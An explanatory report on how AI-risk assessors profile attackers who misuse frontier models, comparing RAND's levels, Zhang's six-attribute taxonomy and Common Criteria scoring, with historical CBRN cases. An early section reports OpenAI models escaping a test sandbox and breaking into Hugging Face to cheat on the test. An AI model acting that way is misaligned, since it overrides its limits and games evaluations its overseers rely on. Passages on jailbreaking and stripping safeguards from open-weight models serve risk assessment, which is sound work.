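# How much money, skill and equipment to assume for an attacker who misuses frontier AI

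## What is an attacker profile, and why does AI risk assessment need one?

An attacker profile describes the money, skill, people, equipment and time that a person or group would bring to an attempt to cause harm. Companies that build advanced AI models, and governments that oversee them, rely on such profiles to decide how dangerous a model is and how well to guard it. They sometimes write the profile down, but often they only assume one, and the assumption affects their decisions without anyone having examined it.

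### The basic terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, for example by having it help write malicious software. It differs from misalignment, where the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Carter Musheno describes a recent case of misalignment in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test. An attacker profile would not have helped anyone foresee the break-in, because no human attacker intended it.

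Two kinds of misuse get most of the attention. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, such as the release of a toxic chemical in a railway station. The other is cyber harm, which includes data theft, attacks on critical infrastructure, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attackers already use AI for cyber harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions.

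A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what means, by what path and to what effect. For example, a gang of five with rented servers might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, lock the patient records and demand payment. The attacker profile is the part about the gang and its means. In its draft voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US standards agency NIST asks developers for something close to a threat model, which it calls a "threat profile", before they train a model. A single model ability may need several threat models, since a criminal organisation and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

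Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from having the model, and the baseline is what the attacker could do without it. If someone would succeed 2 times in 100 with internet search alone and 5 times in 100 with search and a model, the baseline is 2% and the uplift is 3 percentage points. Nobody can measure uplift directly for weapons, so researchers measure performance on safer, related tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments spent up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems. Those with access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) contrasts this result with a randomised trial of 153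 participants, in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, so uplift on computer-based problems may not carry over to laboratory work.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards, meaning measures that make misuse harder. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools and strengthened the encryption of its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. A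 developer can also limit who uses a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, only to a small group of vetted users, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### Distance to harm

Musheno uses a gate and a ladder to show how the attacker and the model combine. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it. Almost every actor, whether a state, a criminal organisation, a laboratory or a lone expert, starts with some rungs in place, such as money, staff, materials, expertise or legal authority. AI can add more by supplying information, writing code, drafting plans or helping when something goes wrong. The actor has to fill any remaining gaps, since a model may explain uranium enrichment but does not supply centrifuges. The gate's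 height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it is, so a low gate can lead to a terrible outcome.

Help with one part of a weapons project generally doesn't make up for the lack of another, which the ladder image can obscure. An attacker with a perfect plan, for example, still can't build a weapon without the materials. NIST points out that serious harm often requires a series of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and that existing controls on physical materials may matter far more than the model does.

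NIST sorts the obstacles into technical, operational and motivational ones. Technical obstacles include tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that is hard to write down, such as getting a laboratory procedure to work. Operational obstacles include facilities, equipment, money, time, headcount and the checks that suppliers run on their customers. NIST expects models to help more readily with a laboratory protocol than with acquiring specialised equipment, but it recognises that a model might also reduce operational obstacles by helping an attacker see which resources are really necessary. The list of things AI cannot supply is therefore a judgement about current models and needs continued checking.

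How much an attacker gains from AI depends on whether the model supplies what that attacker lacks, so the weakest attacker does not always gain the most. In cybercrime, weaker attackers do gain, because underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For nuclear weapons, CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI may lower technical barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civil nuclear plants. An ordinary person with the same model would still have no fissile material.

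### One model, three people

A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose that a biological attack requires a sound plan, laboratory work that succeeds, and the right materials. The chance of overall success is then the product of the three chances, where each one assumes that the earlier steps went well:

P(success) = P(plan) × P(laboratory work) × P(materials)

The figures below are invented, and only the pattern matters. Arrows show the change when the person gets access to the model.

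| Person | Plan | Laboratory work | Materials | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduate with laboratory access | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 → 0.08 |
| Virologist | 0.9 → 0.95 | 0.6 → 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.27 → 0.31 |
| Biology graduate who cannot get materials | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0 | 0 → 0 |

The first graduate's chance rises eightfold and the virologist's by about a seventh, while the second graduate's does not change, even though the model gave both graduates exactly the same help. We therefore can't say whether the model is dangerous without specifying who is using it. The same problem affects attempts to make a capability threshold testable. One criterion in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) is that the model's help leads to a working weapon "across users with a given frequency". With these invented numbers,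 that frequency is 8 in 100 for users like the first graduate, 31 in 100 for users like the virologist, and zero for users like the second graduate.

Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. They think specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. This is plausible but has not been measured, and they warn against comparing uplift figures from studies with such different designs. One finding they cite also fits poorly with the virologist's row in the table. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%. If answers like those helped in the laboratory, the virologist would gain more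 than the table shows, but a test score cannot establish whether they do.

A gain that is proportionally small may not be small in absolute terms. The virologist gains 4 percentage points and the first graduate 7, a much narrower gap than the one between "a seventh" and "eightfold". Chan and colleagues similarly argue that states may get little relative uplift because they start so high, but that a modest improvement could count for more when a state combines it with specialist staff and advanced facilities.

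Unstated profiles also make results hard to compare. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that two developers may appear to measure the same risk while using different baselines. If one reports a large uplift for undergraduates and the other a small uplift for people with doctorates, a reader could conclude that the second model is safer even if the two models are identical.

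### The attacker's three tasks

So far "the attack" has meant the harmful act itself. Someone who wants a model's help may also need to get past a deployed model's safeguards, or steal the model's weights to run it without safeguards. NIST distinguishes these two tasks by the kind of access involved. A customer who jailbreaks a model, by finding an input that makes it give help its safeguards should block, misuses access that the developer granted, while someone who steals the weights gains access without permission.

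A biological attack takes laboratory skill, a jailbreak takes familiarity with AI systems and some persistence, and stealing a model takes either skill at breaking into networks or a helper on the inside. There is little reason to expect one person to have all of these. Zhang therefore scores skill with AI separately from knowledge of the harmful field, and describes two "jagged" attackers, who are strong in some areas and weak in others. One is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone, with months to spend and a shared university laboratory, but with little money and little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer products. The other is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, moderate funds and a fair command of AI tools, but limited knowledge of its targets. Both could be called "moderately capable", but the microbiologist would probably struggle to jailbreak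 a well-defended model and would have almost no chance of stealing one. The criminals would be far better placed to jailbreak the model but couldn't do the laboratory work.

An attacker's skill with AI matters even when no safeguard blocks misuse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI assistance often did worse than the models alone. These novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' abilities, and an attacker who uses AI well would presumably get more of it.

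Google DeepMind has built this separation into its safety policy. In a passage that Zhang quotes, the company reasons that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from CBRN help "are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" on the scale of OC3. OC3 is the third of five attacker levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and it covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The reasoning seems sound for an attacker who has to do everything alone, but attackers can also use other people's work. One person publishes a jailbreak and many others copy it, which is why NIST tells developers to consider what may become public about circumventing their safeguards. Similarly, if a thief leaked stolen weights, others could use them without having to steal them.

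With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the third task disappears and the second becomes much easier. The attacker can switch off external filters, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. Retraining takes some skill, but again only one person needs that skill, because others can download the altered copy.

### Resources, intent and the word "realistic"

Resources determine what an attacker could do, but having them does not imply intent. Most people with dangerous skills don't intend harm; virologists, for example, overwhelmingly want to prevent disease. The six attributes in Zhang's scheme all describe means, and the scheme excludes identity and affiliation by design. A profile of this kind can only support an estimate of how often someone with these means would succeed if they tried. To estimate the level of risk, an assessor also needs to know how many such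 people would try and how much damage each success would do. NIST therefore asks developers to consider motivation, willingness and the number of malicious actors as well as capacity.

Whether someone attempts an attack is a separate question from whether they would succeed, but the two are related. NIST counts perceived difficulty among the motivational obstacles, and suggests that a model could make a complex project look manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. Something like this may already be happening in cybercrime, where some attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model could therefore increase the number of attempts even if it barely changed each attempt's chance of success.

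A realistic attacker is anyone whose combination of means and motive could plausibly occur. This includes many different people, some of them rare. People often use "realistic" to mean the most likely attacker, the sort that makes up most of those who would try, or to dismiss the worst-case attacker, who could do the most damage. Zhang writes that "realism is an actor-relative property". Three months of patient effort is realistic for the microbiologist but not for a gang that wants its money this week.

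The three people in the table show that the most likely attacker, the worst-case attacker and the attacker who accounts for most of the risk added by the model can all be different. Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack: 95 graduates who cannot get materials, 4 graduates with laboratory access and 1 virologist. The most likely attacker is a graduate who cannot get materials, and the model adds nothing to that person's chance of success. The worst case is the virologist, who has the best chance of success with or without the model. The 4 graduates with laboratory access account for most of the expected successes that the model adds, about 0.28 compared with 0.04 for the virologist. If there were instead 4 virologists and 1 graduate with laboratory access, the virologists would account for most of them, about 0.16 compared with 0.07.

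## How can an attacker's money, skill and equipment be measured?

Labels such as "well-resourced" and "moderately skilled" are useful only if people take them to mean roughly the same amounts. Several researchers have therefore built scales for an attacker's means. RAND combines all of these means into one level, while Zhang scores six attributes separately. People who test the security of IT products instead add up points for what a particular attack requires.

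### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies can stop attackers from stealing a model, defines a five-level scale of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. RAND consulted experts from government, the security industry and AI companies before defining the levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps these definitions and extends the study to the theft of research know-how.

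| Level | People | Budget for the operation | Time | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Up to $1,000 | Several days | None at the start | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the target | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
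| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Several months | Major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the target; an insider has access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, such as cybersecurity and human intelligence | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
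| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The levels describe operations rather than organisations. An experienced hacker's random attack is OC1, and a capable group's low-priority attack is OC2. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. To place a state on the scale, an assessor therefore has to estimate both what it could spend and how much it wants the particular target.

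The steps between levels are uneven. From OC3 to OC4, headcount and budget both grow tenfold, so the budget per person stays at $100,000. An OC4 operation is stronger because it has more people, more time and a state's help. From OC4 to OC5, headcount again grows tenfold, but the budget grows a hundredfold.

The budgets also leave out whatever the attacker built earlier. RAND cites an estimate that a way to break into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it many times, so its next attack costs far less than that. Attackers who spend the same amount on an operation may therefore differ greatly in what they can achieve.

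OC3 covers both a ten-person crime syndicate and a lone employee, who has much less money and expertise but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment, even though the defences only partly overlap. That makes sense for a company planning its security spending, but you can't tell from the label "OC3" whether an attacker has a million dollars or an employee's access.

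An attacker's level alone doesn't determine their chance of success, which also depends on the target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered judgements from 20 experts, who thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Such attacks succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake. The higher levels are also less certain, because the experts RAND consulted for the original study agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5.

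The scale is worded generally but describes only people trying to steal something from an organisation, so it does not measure laboratory skill. A highly skilled virologist with no experience of breaking into networks would rank at the bottom.

### Zhang's six attributes

RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, headcount, access and infrastructure, and that its single scale simplifies this variation. Zhang rates each attribute separately, using four tiers for infrastructure and five for each of the others. A complete profile gives one tier, or a range of tiers, for every attribute.

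| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S) | Basic: writes prompts in existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs models on a system they control | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: changes model weights directly | Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Uninformed: no relevant knowledge | Aware: knows concepts, can follow protocols | Educated: some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: carries out work and troubleshoots alone | Authoritative: intuitive mastery, highly innovative |
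| Organisation (C) | Siloed: one person, or two to four sharing all the work | Group: about 4–12, informal leadership | Specialised: 12–30, defined roles | Structured: 30–100, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, formal knowledge management |
| Infrastructure (I) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: purpose-built and under the attacker's control | Extensive: large, sustained facilities | (none) |
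| Money (F) | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000–$50,000 | Moderate: $50,000–$1 million | High: $1–10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time (T) | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Expedient: 24 hours to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: over six months |

Money and infrastructure are scored separately because infrastructure covers what attackers can already use, while money covers what they could still acquire. A university researcher with a well-equipped laboratory but no money would score high on infrastructure and low on money. The infrastructure tiers also distinguish access from control. Someone who uses an employer's laboratory is only "Privileged", because the employer can withdraw access, whereas someone who owns a laboratory is "Dedicated".

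The evidence behind the tiers varies. For AI skill, Zhang adapted STIX, a standard vocabulary that security teams use to share information about attackers. It grades attackers' sophistication from "none" to "strategic". The organisation tiers draw on an analysis of 254 cases from a terrorism database. For money, Zhang looked for clusters in past attackers' spending, then checked the boundaries against current prices. For example, space in a shared commercial laboratory falls in the Low tier, and a private cluster of AI chips for retraining an open-weight model falls in the Moderate tier. Zhang calls the top money tier preliminary because there is little data on such expensive operations.

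The time tiers have a weaker basis. They rest partly on a study of terrorism in the United States, in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates. Zhang writes that the middle half of these attackers took between 20 and about 95 days to plan, but also gives quartile boundaries of 20, 95 and 285 days. If those boundaries are right, the middle half took between 20 and 285 days, and about half the attackers planned for more than three months. The other source is a report by the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before someone detected them. The terrorism figures measure preparation time, which Mandiant's figure leaves out. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both sources as rough guides, but a hacker and a terrorist in the same time tier may not be equally patient.

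This is a master's capstone, and its tiers need more testing before anyone relies on them. Zhang checked the scheme against a published list of qualities of a good taxonomy, such as being concise and easy to extend. That check did not test whether two people rating the same attacker would agree.

Zhang has a single attribute for AI skill, but a scheme from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, divides it into three. In 2024 Rose and colleagues at the centre studied how AI might soon affect biological misuse. According to Zhang's summary, they rated individuals and groups separately on AI research, training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), customising a model, and biological research.

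The finer division can matter because Zhang's "Expert" tier includes both people who retrain an existing model and people who train one from scratch. According to the money tiers, retraining an open-weight model may need a cluster of chips costing less than $1 million, while training a frontier model costs more than $10 million. An assessor worried about an attacker who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model would want to know about customisation skill in particular. However, as Zhang describes them, the four abilities apply only to biology and leave out money, equipment and time.

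### The microbiologist and the criminals

Zhang's full ratings for the radicalised microbiologist and the five-person criminal group show how much the label "moderately capable" hides.

| Attribute | Microbiologist | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | 2 | 3 |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 | 2 |
| Organisation | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 3 |
| Money | 1 | 3 |
| Time | 4 | 2 |

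Adding up the tiers gives the microbiologist 13 and the criminals 15, for averages of about 2.2 and 2.5. The two attackers differ on every attribute, so their similar totals are misleading. The criminals could have at least 50 times as much money, and the microbiologist has at least four times as long to work.

They would also want different things from a model. Zhang suggests that the microbiologist, who already knows the field, would find a model more useful as a collaborator or planning aid than as a source of facts. The criminals know little about their targets, so they would gain more from a model that quickly supplied facts about them. A developer that tested only how well its model answers factual questions could learn a lot about the danger from the criminals but rather little about that from the microbiologist.

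RAND's scale fits neither the microbiologist nor the criminals well. The microbiologist has an OC1 headcount and budget but has months to work, which RAND associates with OC3. The criminals fall between OC2 and OC3 on headcount and could have an OC3 budget, but they want to finish within a week. RAND advises readers to choose the level that fits best and adjust for the differences. For these two attackers, most of the useful information would be in the adjustments.

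The examples also show how easily a rating can go wrong. Zhang writes that the microbiologist has minimal experience with AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which matches tier 1, but assigns tier 2, the tier for people who run models on systems they control. The criminals have rented infrastructure but receive tier 3, which is for infrastructure under the attacker's own control. Moving both ratings down a tier would make the totals 12 and 14, so the comparison still holds. But if the scale's designer can assign ratings that don't match the designer's own descriptions of the attackers, other users will probably disagree with each other quite often.

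### Scoring the attack instead of the attacker

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluator starts with a possible attack, rather than a type of attacker, and assesses how much an attacker would need to carry it out. This is called the attack's "attack potential". The current edition of the method is Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), and GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, gives the range of points for four of the factors used to score an attack.

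| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public information) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity, meaning access | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

Equipment adds further points. Some versions of the method also count other factors. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a separate factor for obtaining samples of the device.

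Suppose that a team wants to break the security of a payment terminal. It buys a terminal, so access is unlimited, and it has only public documentation. The job takes several kinds of expert more than six months. Leaving equipment aside, the score is:

19 (time) + 8 (expertise) + 0 (knowledge) + 0 (access) = 27

Now suppose that a former engineer secretly gives the terminal's critical design details to a friend. With these, the friend, a layperson, can do the job in under a week:

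1 (time) + 0 (expertise) + 11 (knowledge) + 0 (access) = 12

The secret adds 11 points to the score but removes 26 points for time and expertise. If the engineer then posts the details online, the knowledge becomes public and the score drops to 1, although the terminal hasn't changed.

Evaluators convert the points into one of five ratings (Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High), which determines which attacks they consider. In an example from the Swedish defence agency FMV, an evaluation certifies that a product can resist Basic attackers. The evaluator reports any remaining flaws that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit, but does not consider attacks that would require a Moderate attacker or better. A product can therefore pass and still be vulnerable to a stronger attacker, so buyers need to know which level of attacker the evaluator assumed.

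The smartcard version would be particularly useful for AI because it scores discovering an attack separately from carrying it out. According to GlobalPlatform, expertise can add up to 7 points for discovery and 6 for execution, and knowledge of the target can add up to 9 for discovery and 5 for execution. Separate scores would reflect how much less skill it takes to copy a jailbreak than to find one. GlobalPlatform also says that existing methods hardly cover attacks with several parts, which limits their use for something like a biological attack.

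### Problems with adding tiers together

Tier numbers rank attackers but do not measure the distance between them. On Zhang's money scale, the upper limit rises fiftyfold from tier 1 to tier 2, twentyfold from tier 2 to tier 3 and tenfold from tier 3 to tier 4. The totals of 13 and 15 are therefore not real quantities. If Zhang had split the Low tier at $10,000, where OC2 ends, the criminals would move up to tier 4 for money and their total would rise to 16, with no change in the money they had. Zhang avoids this mistake and insists that the combination of tiers is what matters. But decision-makers like single numbers and may be tempted to add the six digits together.

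Without a total score, an assessor can call one attacker more capable than another only if the first scores at least as high on every attribute. Often neither attacker does. The criminals, for example, score higher than the microbiologist on AI skill, organisation, infrastructure and money, but lower on knowledge and time. To rank them, the assessor has to specify a task, such as laboratory work or ransomware.

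The Common Criteria add up scores for an attacker's resources, using explicit weights. Going from the least time to the most adds 18 points, and going from a layperson to several kinds of expert adds 8, so extra time can count for more than twice as much as extra expertise. These weights are for IT products, and there is no particular reason to expect them to hold for biology. Adding scores also implies that plenty of one resource can make up for a lack of another. This is sometimes true, since experts work faster than beginners, but a sum can't represent a resource that the attacker can't do without, such as the materials for a weapon.

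### Attributes that move together

Zhang argues that the six attributes are distinct and that a tier on one does not constrain the tiers on the others. In theory this allows 12,500 profiles, but most of them don't describe any real attacker. For example, an institution with more than 100 members is unlikely to have less than $1,000, and someone who attacks within 24 hours of deciding to do so won't have built a private laboratory.

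Large organisations tend to have more money, better equipment and more patience than individuals, and this is the best defence of RAND's single scale. Its five budgets fall in order into Zhang's five money tiers, one in each, and headcount and time rise with them. RAND has in effect picked five common combinations out of the 12,500. That may be enough detail for assessing an ordinary criminal group or intelligence agency. The single scale works badly for people who have a lot of one resource but little of another, such as insiders and lone scientists. They may be rare, but they include some of the people who most worry biosecurity researchers.

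The attributes also affect one another over time, because an attacker can convert one resource into another. Zhang describes money as a way to get computing power, laboratory access, staff and outside services. The criminals could afford to rent laboratory space, which would improve their infrastructure. Buying knowledge would be harder, because they would have to find a willing biologist and trust that person not to report them. Some tacit knowledge also belongs to teams that have worked together for a long time, so hiring one member would not bring all of it. If the criminals planned to act within a week, they wouldn't have time to do any of this.

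Attackers can also trade with each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who steals a method for training AI models may lack the computing power to use it, but could sell it to someone who has enough. An assessor who profiled only the thief would underestimate the danger. Assessors should therefore treat a profile as a starting point and ask what the attacker could buy, learn or sell in the time available.

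### When AI replaces skill or people

AI makes all of these scales harder to use because it can substitute for what they measure. Zhang defines domain knowledge as what attackers know independently of AI. This makes sense for measuring how much a model adds, but it can set the baseline too low. A person in the "Aware" tier who uses a freely available model may already perform like someone in the "Educated" tier, so only improvement beyond that would count as uplift from a new model.

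Money can now buy ability more directly, too. Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when they had larger token budgets. A token budget is the amount of model output a user can pay for on one task. An attacker with $100,000 might once have hired two skilled people, but could now spend some of that money on running a model for longer. Two attackers with equal skill and the same model may therefore get quite different results if one is richer.

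The effect on headcount may be larger still. Zhang argues that a big organisation can divide up the work and pursue several lines at once, which one person can't do, however skilled with technology. This is less convincing now that one person can run many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in parallel. In the intrusion described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI did 80–90% of the work. If the same share applied to an operation that would otherwise need ten people, the remaining work would be enough for one or two. This is only a rough guide, since the last 10–20% may need several kinds of expert, and it applies to computer work, not to laboratory work.

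RAND's definitions handle this better than the table of headcounts suggests. OC3 covers operations that are "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. A single person whose AI agents did work of the same quality would therefore count as OC3, even with a budget of a few thousand dollars. The level still describes how strong the attack is, but no longer indicates how many people or how much money it took. An investigator who finds a lone suspect with little money can't conclude that the attack was at OC1 or OC2.

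Zhang's tiers have the opposite problem. They still describe the attacker's own means accurately, but the same means can produce a stronger attack each time a better model appears. Identical profiles written in 2024 and 2026 would describe people with the same money, training and equipment but very different abilities. To keep the profiles comparable, the assessor has to record which AI tools each attacker could already use.

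## What resources have chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attackers had?

Non-state attackers have rarely tried to cause mass harm with CBRN weapons, and have succeeded even more rarely. Those who tried had very different resources. One was a wealthy cult with its own laboratories, and another, according to the FBI, was a single government scientist. There is much more evidence about ordinary terrorists, who mostly spend a few thousand dollars and use conventional weapons.

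### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with thousands of members, including science graduates. It turned to violence after failing to gain influence in elections and set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*.

The cult started with biological weapons. In 1990 it released a toxin near Japan's parliament, US military bases and other sites, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. By 1992 it had switched to anthrax, which it released over a neighbourhood in 1993. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of a smell, but no human injuries were reported. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the cult's programme the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme unearthed to date, and concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult.

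Its chemical weapons were more successful. In 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing at least seven people. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Zhang puts the cost of the sarin programme at about $69 million in 2026 dollars, drawing on *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016). The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, also in 2026 dollars, and killed nearly 3,000 people, so Aum spent over 75 times as much and killed far fewer people. But the cult attacked Tokyo in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and with more time it might have killed many more.

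Aum Shinrikyo failed at biological weapons but partly succeeded at chemical ones, with the same wealth and leaders. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," said Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). With chemical weapons, he thought, someone with the right training can follow a recipe. The cult's chief chemist had a graduate degree in chemistry, so Aum's sarin is poor evidence about what a novice could do.

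Much of what is publicly known about the cult's programmes comes from this study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, second edition, 2012). According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the study draws on interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row. The interviewees knew the work at first hand, but they were recalling events from more than 15 years earlier and may have had reasons to play down their own part.

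### The Rajneeshees and the anthrax letters

In 1984 leaders of the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, caused a salmonella outbreak in the nearby town of The Dalles, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. It made 751 people ill and killed nobody. A small group carried out the attack using the commune's own clinic and laboratory, so it must have cost far less than Aum's programmes. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff, and learned of the attack only about a year later, after the commune's leaders fell out.

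In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to US media organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. He had about two decades of experience with anthrax and could use his employer's laboratory, so he would have needed almost no money of his own.

Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The best-known example of a lone insider is therefore unproven, although many people find the case against him convincing.

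| Attack or programme | People | Money | Time | Facilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Small group within a commune | Probably little | Months | Commune's clinic and laboratory | 751 ill, no deaths |
| Aum, biological | Cult members, some with scientific training | Part of the cult's large funds | At least three years | Cult's own laboratories | No reported human injuries |
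| Aum, sarin | Cult members, including a trained chemist | About $69 million in 2026 dollars | Within five years of the first laboratory | Cult's own laboratories and plant | At least 20 deaths in two attacks |
| Anthrax letters, on the FBI's account | One specialist | Almost none of his own | Weeks, after two decades of practice | Employer's laboratory | 5 deaths, 17 others ill |

Among the biological attackers in the table, the lone specialist had a tiny fraction of the cult's money but did far more harm. Ranking attackers by budget or headcount would therefore have wrongly placed the cult above the specialist. Across the whole table, though, the most expensive programme killed the most people.

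### State programmes

States have run much larger programmes. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted for decades, continuing after the country signed the treaty banning such weapons. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, far more than the 2001 letters did.

Syria's chemical weapons programme is a more recent example. In 2013 Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and associated munitions, which other countries then destroyed, according to the UK government's *Eroding norms and emerging threats* (2025). Syria has revised that declaration 13 times, and there is international agreement that the original was far from complete. International investigations have found the Assad regime responsible for at least nine chemical attacks on its own people.

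A biological or chemical attack doesn't necessarily need thousands of staff. These states wanted large stockpiles that would work reliably in war, while a terrorist might need only a small amount and might accept a high chance of failure. States sometimes want small amounts too. The UK government blames Russia for using a nerve agent in Britain in 2018, and a nerve agent killed the North Korean leader's half-brother in Malaysia in 2017. But these attackers could rely on existing weapons programmes, which a new group couldn't.

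### What terrorists usually spend

Most terrorists have far less money than Aum had. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) uses court documents and media reports to estimate what 40 cells spent on plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013.

| Estimated cost of the plot | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| Stopped before spending anything | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100–$1,000 | 4 |
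| $1,000–$10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000–$20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| No estimate possible | 2 |

Three quarters of the cells spent less than $10,000, and nearly all of them chose conventional weapons. About half paid for everything themselves, mostly from wages, savings or petty crime, and only a quarter had help from an international terrorist organisation. Even so, almost a third of the cells had trouble raising enough money. The ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, also concludes that the vast majority of attacks in Europe do not require large sums (ICCT, 2017).

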